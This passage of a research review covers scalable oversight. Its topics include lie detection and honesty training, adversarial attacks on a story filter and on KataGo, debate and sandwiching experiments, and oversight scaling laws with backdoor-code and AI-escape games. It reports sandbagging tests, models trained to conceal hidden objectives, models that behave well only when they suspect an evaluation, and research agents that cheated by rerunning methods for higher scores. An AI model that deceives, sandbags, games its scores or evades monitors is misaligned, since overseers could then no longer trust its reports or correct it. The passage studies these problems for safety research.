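In one test, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two. In another test, the models judged political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every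 method matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness.

Other tests varied the training data. Developers trying to catch malicious computer commands, for instance, would have mostly harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, the only method that scored above 0.75 was a probe trained on an unrelated easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. That probe scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics.

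The researchers also trained probes to be right on easy labelled questions and consistent on hard unlabelled ones. This is close to Christiano's original design, but with a consistency formula in place of people's plausibility checks. The training sometimes helped but wasn't reliable, which supports the commenter who doubted that such checks would be enough to secure honesty. The result doesn't settle the commenter's disagreement with Christiano, because the probes only had to satisfy one simple kind of consistency, while Christiano imagined people adding new checks until they could find no more contradictions.

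Canavan and colleagues could see the methods fail because they knew the answers to these questions, except for the value judgements, which they knew had no right answer. They point out that a failure on a real uncheckable question could stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

### Training liars to be honest

Most of these experiments test whether a model can be made to give *correct* answers. To study honesty, researchers need models that say things they believe to be false. In November 2025, Anthropic's alignment team compared ways to make such models honest and ways to catch them lying. According to DAIR.AI's summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, the study covered five settings. General honesty fine-tuning raised the models' honesty from 27% to 65%. Asking a model separately whether it had lied detected lies with AUROC scores of 0.82 to 0.88, even for models trained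 to lie.

These simple methods did better than probes and other methods that work with a model's internal activity. But 65% still leaves many lies, and *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of safety papers, concluded that none of the methods looked like a real success. The researchers had also chosen settings in which they could recognise a lie, so the models weren't hiding anything the researchers couldn't check.

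Detecting new kinds of lie has proved harder. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on detectors trained with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The models had fabricated reasoning, denied abilities they had, or contradicted facts they stated correctly when not pushed to lie. ZenML's *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors for AI Safety* (2026) reports that training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but detectors scored only about 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than a model simply told to look for lies. The detectors had apparently learned surface features of particular lies. A superhuman model's lies might differ from the training examples far more than these kinds of lie differed from each other.

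The models in such studies may not be lying. If researchers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may repeat the sentence by reflex. *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney, Africa and Irving, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie. For most families, it found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. This makes both failures and successes in earlier studies hard to interpret, because a lie detector may fail when the model isn't lying, and a model that stops repeating a trained falsehood may not have become more honest. The team built 13 new models and verified their hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning, a check that works only if people can read and trust that reasoning.

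Researchers also disagree about what kind of training makes honesty spread. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models on true or false answers to narrow questions, such as whether an author is male or female. In some versions, the final answer contradicted the reasoning. The training changed the models' behavior on unrelated tests of censorship, flattery and honesty, but the effect was the same whether the answers were true or false. By contrast, *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that self-report fine-tuning, which teaches a model to admit its factual mistakes, made models more honest in very different situations.

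One possible explanation is that models get practice in honesty from admitting mistakes, which requires contradicting what they just said, but not from answering easy questions correctly, where they have no incentive to answer otherwise. If so, training on more checkable facts may do little to make a model honest about uncheckable ones, and developers would do better to train on situations where it has an incentive to lie. Both kinds of training still need examples that somebody can recognise as honest.

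### An overseer trained on experiments

Another approach is to turn an uncheckable question into an experiment that people can run. In July 2026, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the inventors of CCS, published a plan for this in Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI models' behaviour, wants to train an "oversight assistant" specialised in answering questions about another model.

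Suppose someone asks when a model sandbags, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Nobody can look up the answer, but a short program can test for one form of it:

1. Another AI model writes 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems that could belong to a benchmark.
2. The model under study does each task twice, once with the label "safety eval" and once without it.
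3. A judging model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average was more than 1.5 points lower with the label, and then prints the description of the tasks.

An AI model reads descriptions of experiments in research papers and writes about 100,000 programs based on them. Running a program gives a definite result, which the assistant learns to predict. With about 10,000 different inputs for each program, this makes about a billion training examples. It doesn't matter if a program misrepresents the paper, because the assistant learns from what the program printed.

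Because the printout gives the result before the description, an assistant that predicts the next words has to work out what kind of task would have produced that result. The same skill lets it propose tasks on which a model is likely to sandbag. Reinforcement learning would then help it find rare behaviour, and people would teach it to translate questions from ordinary language into programs.

The assistant returns a program and proposed inputs that a person can run, so its word is not the final evidence. This reduces how much honesty has to generalise but does not remove the difficulty. The program for sandbagging would miss a model that recognised both versions as tests and did badly on both. Some programs look for a hidden objective by asking a judging model whether a reply serves it, and the judge could miss a subtle enough reply. The plan relies on human ratings to establish whether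 a program captures the question, so people still have to recognise when it doesn't.

A commenter on an earlier Transluce post, *Oversight Assistants*, asked how to train oversight assistants on tasks that are hard to verify, such as spotting cheating that fools expert programmers. Steinhardt's answer is to train on results that a program can produce and rely on the assistant to apply what it learns to new questions. Transluce plans to test this in stages, beginning with about 10,000 training examples and models of one to eight billion parameters. The early stages test whether training on many kinds of experiment helps with each one, and the later stages test whether the assistant can handle tasks without further training. Programs can score all of these tests, so good results would show transfer between checkable experiments. Translating a person's question into a program would still depend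 on human judgement.

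## Does robustness improve as systems become more capable?

Honesty training needs somebody who can tell a true answer from a false one, and robustness training also needs somebody who can find the inputs on which a system fails. Developers can train only against failures that testers have found, and those testers work with current models, users and attackers. A more capable model may avoid the old failures because it understands more, but it may also fail in new situations or against more capable attackers.

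### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a system robust against deliberate attack, the strictest of the three senses of robustness. It is a loop:

1. Developers train a model on ordinary examples.
2. Attackers, who may be people or programs, search for inputs that make it fail.
3. A judge checks each result and labels the real failures.
4. Developers add the labelled examples to the training data and train the model again.
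5. The attackers start on the new model, and the loop continues until they find too few failures to be worth the effort.

The loop of attack and training can't fix a failure that no attacker finds. Suppose a model can fail in 1,000 ways and the attackers can find 900 of them. If training fixes all 900, the attackers will report a failure rate of zero. They would report the same rate if they could find only 500 and training fixed those.

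Fixing a model's failures on the attackers' examples also doesn't guarantee that it will avoid other failures of the same kind. The model may learn to spot peculiarities of those examples instead of learning what makes them failures. Researchers disagree about whether training on ever harder cases teaches a model to extrapolate beyond them.

### Redwood's attempt at near-perfect reliability

In 2022, Redwood Research tried to use this loop to build a system with no failures that anyone could find (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). The researchers practised on a harmless task, in which one language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. Another model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury to a character, and the system discarded sentences that scored too high. The researchers treated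 every injury that got through as if it were a catastrophe.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, mostly harmless. Contractors then wrote 1,492 examples meant to fool it, GPT-3 helped turn these into 12,514 paraphrases, and contractors using an editing tool produced 4,904 more examples. The researchers also rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. This threw out around a quarter of harmless excerpts, but people rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

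| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary excerpts | 2 | 2 |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The failure rate on ordinary excerpts was below 0.1%, but it was equally low before the adversarial training, and the strict threshold explains much of it. Adversarial training did make failures harder to find, but this was measured by the effort contractors needed in 2022, and nobody knows how that relates to the effort a much more capable attacker would need.

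The team later decided that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies on the spot. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. Without the strict threshold, the classifier also labeled as harmless over 99% of a held-out set of the contractors' tool-assisted examples, although most of the tool-assisted examples in its training data were injurious. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to flag typical signs of these attacks. They didn't consider the project a proper negative result, since they could have trained more often on fresh attacks and asked contractors for worse injuries instead of borderline ones.

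A reader asked GPT-3, a much larger model than the team's classifier, to go through the exploding-eyes passage sentence by sentence, and it found the injury. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because they had written the passage to fool their own classifier. To compare the two models, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tool and measure how long it took to find a passage that fooled it.

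Redwood's classifier had only 304 million parameters and could miss an injury because it misread the story, so a larger model would probably have missed fewer. The catastrophes that worry the Redwood team most, such as an AI system hacking into the data centre where it runs, require great skill, and a model able to cause them only has to refrain from doing so. The team considers this a reason for optimism, provided that training gives the model the right incentives. It also means that a classifier's accidental mistakes are limited evidence about a capable system's deliberate actions.

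### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

Go programs allow a cleaner test because they have been far better than people for years. In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading program that learned by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It also searches through possible continuations before each move. The length of this search is measured in "visits", and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

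Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights. An early adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting KataGo to end the game while behind on points. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

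So they trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
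| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but a search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. People can also learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

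By contrast, when the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, played KataGo by ordinary means in July 2026, Shin *received* two extra stones and a time advantage, and won two games to one. The handicap was necessary because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). The contrast is striking even though the two opponents were different versions of KataGo with different settings.

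### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They first ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. They also built a Go program on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, in case the vulnerability came from KataGo's older design, which processes the board in small patches.

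| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against an adversary from outside the loop | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The adversary from outside the training loop won just 4% at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of training, KataGo also lost only a few per cent of its games against attacks it had already faced, but defending it against new attacks was much harder.

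Most of the new attacks still used a ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that a rule of thumb for judging whether stones are safe usually works but fails when a group loops back on itself. People usually grasp the exception after a few examples. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more of them. But rings can differ in size, the groups inside them and how those groups threaten each other, and Wu says nobody knows how to make a network reliable across all the combinations.

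Tseng and colleagues also found a failure unrelated to rings. An adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from taking stones back. KataGo's network received information about this rule as an input, but Wu found that the network's predictions for such positions did not change with the version of the rule in force. The same shape is harmless in most games, so the network had apparently learned to treat it as always harmless.

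A different network design may still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated KataGo's type of layer with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the ring-building adversary, the attack probability fell from 70% to 24%. This is a large improvement, but the attack was already known, and the earlier defences also did well against known attacks. Training on far more attacks might also help, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

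Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because an attacker can only make legal moves and playing well against an attacker doesn't conflict with playing well in general. The results are therefore strong evidence that superhuman average skill can exist without worst-case reliability. They aren't evidence about honesty or intent, since KataGo's confident estimates were mistakes rather than deception. The attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against a fixed copy of KataGo, an advantage they might lack elsewhere.

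*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a digital card game. Two programs that were nearly equal in ordinary matches against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers ran only one such test per program, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Size, training and thinking time in language models

Language models accept any text, which gives attackers much more freedom than they have in Go. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared models of different sizes on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example, but they needed more computation for the same gain in robustness.

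Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. When defenders doubled their compute, attackers could keep up by less than doubling theirs. For example, if attackers need 40% more compute each time defenders double theirs, then after five doublings the defenders use 32 times as much as at the start and the attackers about 5.4 times as much. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers thought that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with large, adversarially trained models.

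In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more computation to reason before answering made them more robust to a range of attacks. The models became more robust, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero, although there were important exceptions.

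This is better news for transfer than most results from adversarial training. The researchers had not trained the models on attacks for these tasks, and the extra reasoning didn't depend on the form of the attack, so the defence was not limited to failures testers had already found. But the measured success rate covers only the attacks the researchers tried. KataGo's record of 0 losses in 50 games also looked excellent until the adversary had more training.

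Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One possible reason is that each extra step of visible reasoning is another chance to include something an attacker wants. If that chance is 0.1% per step, the chance of it happening at least once is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract it, or exploit a model that uses tools while it reasons.

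*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. On this hypothesis, a model that is already robust gains more than a fragile one. When the researchers weakened their attacks on images, so that the altered images stayed closer to the fragile models' training data, those models began to benefit from extra reasoning too.

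If this explanation is right, more reasoning extends the robustness a model already has and helps least on the unfamiliar inputs that transfer depends on. A superhuman model might encounter many such inputs, or its training might be so broad that few inputs would be unfamiliar. Tests on the models of 2024 and 2025 can't show which of these will happen, but developers can use them to measure whether reasoning helps less as inputs move away from the training data.

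### Who recognises the failure?

A robustness result can depend on human judgement even when a program carries out the attack.

| Experiment | What establishes that the system failed |
|---|---|
| Redwood's story filter | Two contractors label each example, and a third breaks ties |
| Go and the card game | The rules decide who won |
| Size of language models | The dataset already has the right label, such as "spam" |
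| Thinking time | Researchers specify beforehand what a successful attack would achieve |

Of these cases, only the games need no person to recognise a failure, because the rules determine who wins. The nine rounds of training against KataGo could therefore have continued indefinitely, however far the players surpassed people, yet new adversaries kept winning. Being able to recognise failures reliably is not enough, because something still has to find them.

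Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that overseers could recognise a catastrophe in any example they examined during training, but that checking every output would be too expensive once the system was in use. The first assumption is reasonable when the catastrophe is an injury in a story, but it would not hold for a model that designs new compounds, some with hazards that no chemist understands.

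In that situation, the loop could do harm. Suppose attackers bring the chemists 1,000 dangerous designs, and the chemists recognise 900 of them. If the other 100 enter the training data labelled as safe, training makes the model more likely to produce designs like them, even as the failure rate the chemists measure goes down. As a precaution, Redwood's researchers treated every training example that a contractor marked "Unsure" as an injury. Doing the same here would help with designs the chemists were unsure about, but not with dangerous designs they confidently labelled as safe.

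## How could transfer be estimated before superhuman systems exist?

Chemists can't count the dangerous designs they confidently mark as safe, but researchers can set up experiments in which one group misses such mistakes and a better-informed group counts them. Most ways of estimating transfer in advance use some version of this setup, in which the overseer works without the answers and the experimenter keeps them for scoring. The source of those answers largely determines what each method leaves uncertain.

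### Overseers who know less than the examiners

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment now known as sandwiching, because the model's knowledge lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a subject, such as medicine, in which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than specialists.
2. People without medical training try to get good advice out of the model. They may train it, question it or have other models criticise it, but they may not ask a doctor.
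3. Doctors grade the advice.

If the doctors think the advice is about as good as what they could have got from the model themselves, the method has made up for what the non-experts didn't know.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People chatted with a language model they knew was unreliable while answering exam questions outside their expertise and questions about long passages they had too little time to read. They did better than either the model alone or people without help. But nobody had given the model a reason to mislead them.

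In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person chooses between them. If one copy argues for a false answer, the other has a reason to expose it. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described the goal as getting correct answers to factual questions "no human could otherwise answer".

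Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not.

| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 76% |

Debate cut people's error rate from 40% to 12%. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations, so an honest debater could often win by finding the right sentence. These judges lacked information, whereas the overseer of a superhuman system may have all the information and not understand it, like the drone operator who receives every laser reading. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also ran debates without a hidden text, and these did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

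The tasks in these experiments, such as answering a two-choice question about a short story, are also much smaller than the one Michael (2024) has in mind in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. That task would have an AI write a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment for readers who don't understand the science well enough to say whether the report is right.

Researchers can easily spoil a sandwiching experiment by letting the experts' grades influence their choice of method. Suppose ten methods are equally good, but random grading error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The method with the highest grade will be about 4.6 points above the average by luck. Researchers who report that method have used the experts to pick it, which nobody could do with a superhuman model. A stricter experiment would require the non-experts to choose a method before any expert saw the results.

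Even a strict version covers only what experts know. Much of what doctors know is in textbooks, and a model that has read them may have learned that knowledge as something people say.

### How fast does oversight fail as the gap widens?

A sandwiching experiment usually gives a result for one gap between overseer and model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the gap to look for a trend. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

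1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a deficit of 400 points gives 1/11, or about 9%.

The method has four steps:

1. Language models play a game in which one, the Guard, tries to catch the other, the Houdini. Researchers pair Guards and Houdinis of many different strengths.
2. The results give each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini.
3. The researchers plot both against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.
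4. They fit a line to each set of points and use the lines to estimate how a Guard would do against a Houdini with a higher general rating.

The lines can be flat at either end, because a small gain in ability doesn't help a model that is too weak to understand the game or one that already plays perfectly. Engels and colleagues found this shape in a simple game where players take turns counting up by one to four and whoever reaches 21 wins. They then used four games that are more like oversight.

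| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As villagers, find the one killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guard | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge does little better than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time. Debate still looks far better than the other games because random play almost never wins those. The main debate results come from TruthfulQA, where there is no hidden story to quote, which may partly explain why they are so much worse than Khan's.

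These estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, that model becomes the next Guard, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that at equal general ability the Guard has a 200-point advantage in the game, that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game, and that the target model is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability. In one step, the Guard is 300 points behind in the game and succeeds 15% of the time. In two steps of 250 points, each Guard is 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so the chance that both steps succeed is 18%. With three equal steps, the overall chance is 16%.

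So the chain hardly helps here. But if the Guard had a 1,000-point advantage at equal ability and the target were 1,000 points above the Guard, one step would succeed 50% of the time and four steps about 95%. Chains work when the game strongly favours the Guard at equal ability. If it favours the Houdini instead, a single step is best, though its odds of success are still poor.

Estimates like these are useful for comparing oversight methods, though I would not put weight on the individual percentages.

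The models misbehaved because they were prompted to, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the AI in the role-play had escaped. The trend in Backdoor Code is also less alarming than it looks. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no better hidden.

The weakest assumption in this way of predicting transfer is that the fitted straight lines will continue. The calculation also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next, but several steps could fail together if one model passed a subtle flaw on to its successor.

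### Do fixes carry over to larger models?

A more direct approach is to fix a failure in a small model and test whether the same fix works on a bigger one. Anthropic published the largest study of this kind, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), in August 2026. In it, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and jailbreaks. Five agents at a time worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and submit it to a separate program for scoring.

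For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.91 would have closed 85% of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This scoring rule mattered because fixes that the agents tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise.

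For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judging model rates the worst thing that happens.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and together covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method did better on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

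All of this depended on public benchmarks that supplied the answers, which is partly why the researchers chose these failures. They contrast these failures with eliciting latent knowledge, where no benchmark can settle whether a fix has worked. The study is good evidence that a fix can still work in a modestly larger model when someone can measure the failure. It can't show that a fix would work on failures nobody can recognise, where an agent would have no score to improve.

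The models were also small, with two to seven billion parameters, and the check for side effects was loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but all ten passed the check because the test was too small to rule out chance.

In another experiment, closer to what developers will need, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A score of 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the two-point capability gap is very small, and the early version had already had some alignment-related training.

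Paul Christiano's expectations fit this pattern. According to Patel's summary in the introduction to a November interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

AI agents that run studies may cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating that the researchers caught. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspicious cases, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots.

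### Mathematics and physics as testing grounds

In some fields, models now exceed most people, and it is still possible to check who is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists several recent results, including AI agents' solutions to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the "dying percolation conjecture", both with formal proofs that a computer can check.

A proof checker could replace the doctors as the source of correct answers in a sandwiching experiment. Researchers could train a model on the judgements of mathematicians who have no checker, ask it which of 200 open statements are true, and score it later as proofs and refutations appear. Unlike the doctors' answers, these proofs and refutations would not be in any textbook when the model answered.

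The most informative statements would be those that mathematicians expected to be true but that turned out to be false, because an honest model with the relevant insight would answer differently from a human simulator. One example is the unit distance conjecture, which was disproved in 2026.

The scores would cover only statements that somebody had settled, which may be the easier ones. A checker establishes that a formal statement follows from its definitions, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. Few questions about medicines or company strategy can be stated formally.

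The physics benchmark TheoPhysEval is a little closer to ordinary research. Experts contributed its 50 unpublished problems, most of which would take a leading specialist a day or less. One is to calculate the "Page time" of a particular black-string configuration, which requires finding a paper about a five-dimensional version, adapting the equations to four dimensions and solving them numerically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3.

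Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

Training on the original answer key would have penalised the model for being right and favoured a human simulator. The experts could see their errors once they looked again, so these questions were still checkable, but not by comparing answers with the key alone.

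The experts rechecked their answers because Astra's were different. If a model's answer has the same mistake as the answer key, it is marked correct and nobody has a reason to recheck the problem. A test like this can therefore show where a model is better than its examiners, but it is poor at finding errors that the model and the examiners share.

The grading can also miss faulty reasoning. The team asked for numbers that a program could compare, to avoid relying on a language model as judge. But *PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark for theoretical physics, is built on the premise that numerical agreement alone doesn't make an analytical argument valid. A model can reach the right number despite a faulty step, and the same fault may lead to a wrong answer on another problem.

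The benchmark also leaves out the parts of research that are hardest to check, since every problem was well defined and used known techniques. In the team's experience, current agents are not good at choosing interesting problems or at switching to a more promising one halfway. Experts often disagree on those judgements, so a score of 98% on calculations does little to predict how far to trust a model's advice about what to study.

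### Models with planted flaws

Experimenters can hold back a fact about the model instead of facts about the world. They train the model to have a flaw, then test whether people or methods can find the flaw without prior information about it. The experimenters know what the flaw is because they put it there, even if the model is very capable.

The "quirky" models that answered wrongly for Bob were an example. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic went further and trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to conceal this. They gave the model to four teams who knew only that something was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

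Anthropic has since developed introspection adapters, which enable a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. An adapter also works on models fine-tuned very differently from those it was built for, which is a useful kind of transfer.

A planted flaw may not resemble one that develops by itself. Wen and colleagues' detector, for instance, worked well on planted flaws but not on those that arose in RLHF. Suppose a method finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, or 90%. If only half of natural flaws resemble the planted ones, and the method finds 90% of those but none of the others, it finds only 45% of natural flaws. Nobody can calculate what share of natural flaws resemble planted ones without first finding the natural flaws.

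Another limit is that researchers can only plant flaws they can describe. A model trained to prefer one company's products is a fair test of whether an auditor can find a hidden preference. It is much weaker evidence about a model whose aims involve concepts people have no words for, which is the case that worried Christiano and colleagues in their writing on ontology identification.

### When the model suspects a test

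All behavioural evidence has a further weakness, which is that the model may notice it is in a test. Let s be the share of tests in which it suspects this, f its failure rate when it doesn't, and g its failure rate when it does. The rate that researchers observe is

(1 − s)f + sg.

They want to know f. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior, g equals f and the test is accurate. If the model always behaves well when it is suspicious, g is zero and the test measures only (1 − s)f.

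s can be very high. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If such a model failed 5% of the time when unsuspecting and never when suspicious, 1,000 tests would produce two failures, instead of the 50 expected if it were never suspicious.

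That is the worst case. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and may then do what it would have done anyway. The 96% figure shows how often the tests could mislead, but it doesn't establish whether they do. To find out, researchers would have to change how suspicious the model is and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Researchers can't always tell how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Monitors typically read the text in which a model plans its actions, and AISI reports that several properties that make this possible are getting weaker. If a model stopped writing down its suspicions, the measured level of suspicion would fall even though the suspicions remained.

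A training method might improve a model's audit scores by making it better at recognising audits. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

If a model suspects it is being tested, some kinds of evidence become less reliable than others. A formal proof is valid whatever the model suspected while writing it. A test of ability gives at least a lower limit, because a model can pretend to be worse at physics than it is but can't pretend to be better. Tests of honesty give no such limit, because a dishonest model can easily behave honestly for as long as it thinks someone is checking.

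Results could fail to transfer even if the model doesn't recognise the test, as long as it can tell which questions people can check. In a sandwiching experiment, the non-experts may be unable to grade medical advice, but the model could reasonably predict that a doctor will read it. An experiment would need questions that people can check but the model predicts they can't. Such questions become harder to find as models learn more about what people know.

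### Proofs and safety cases for debate

An argument about how training works doesn't depend on the model being unaware that it is being tested. Like the builder's strategies in the ELK game, it can fail on paper, but it can also cover questions that experiments can't test. Debate has the most developed theory of this kind, beginning with *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018).

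Debate lets a judge settle a long argument by checking a small part of it. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, too many for the judge to read. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds one step is left, and the judge checks it. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly answer questions much too hard to work through alone.

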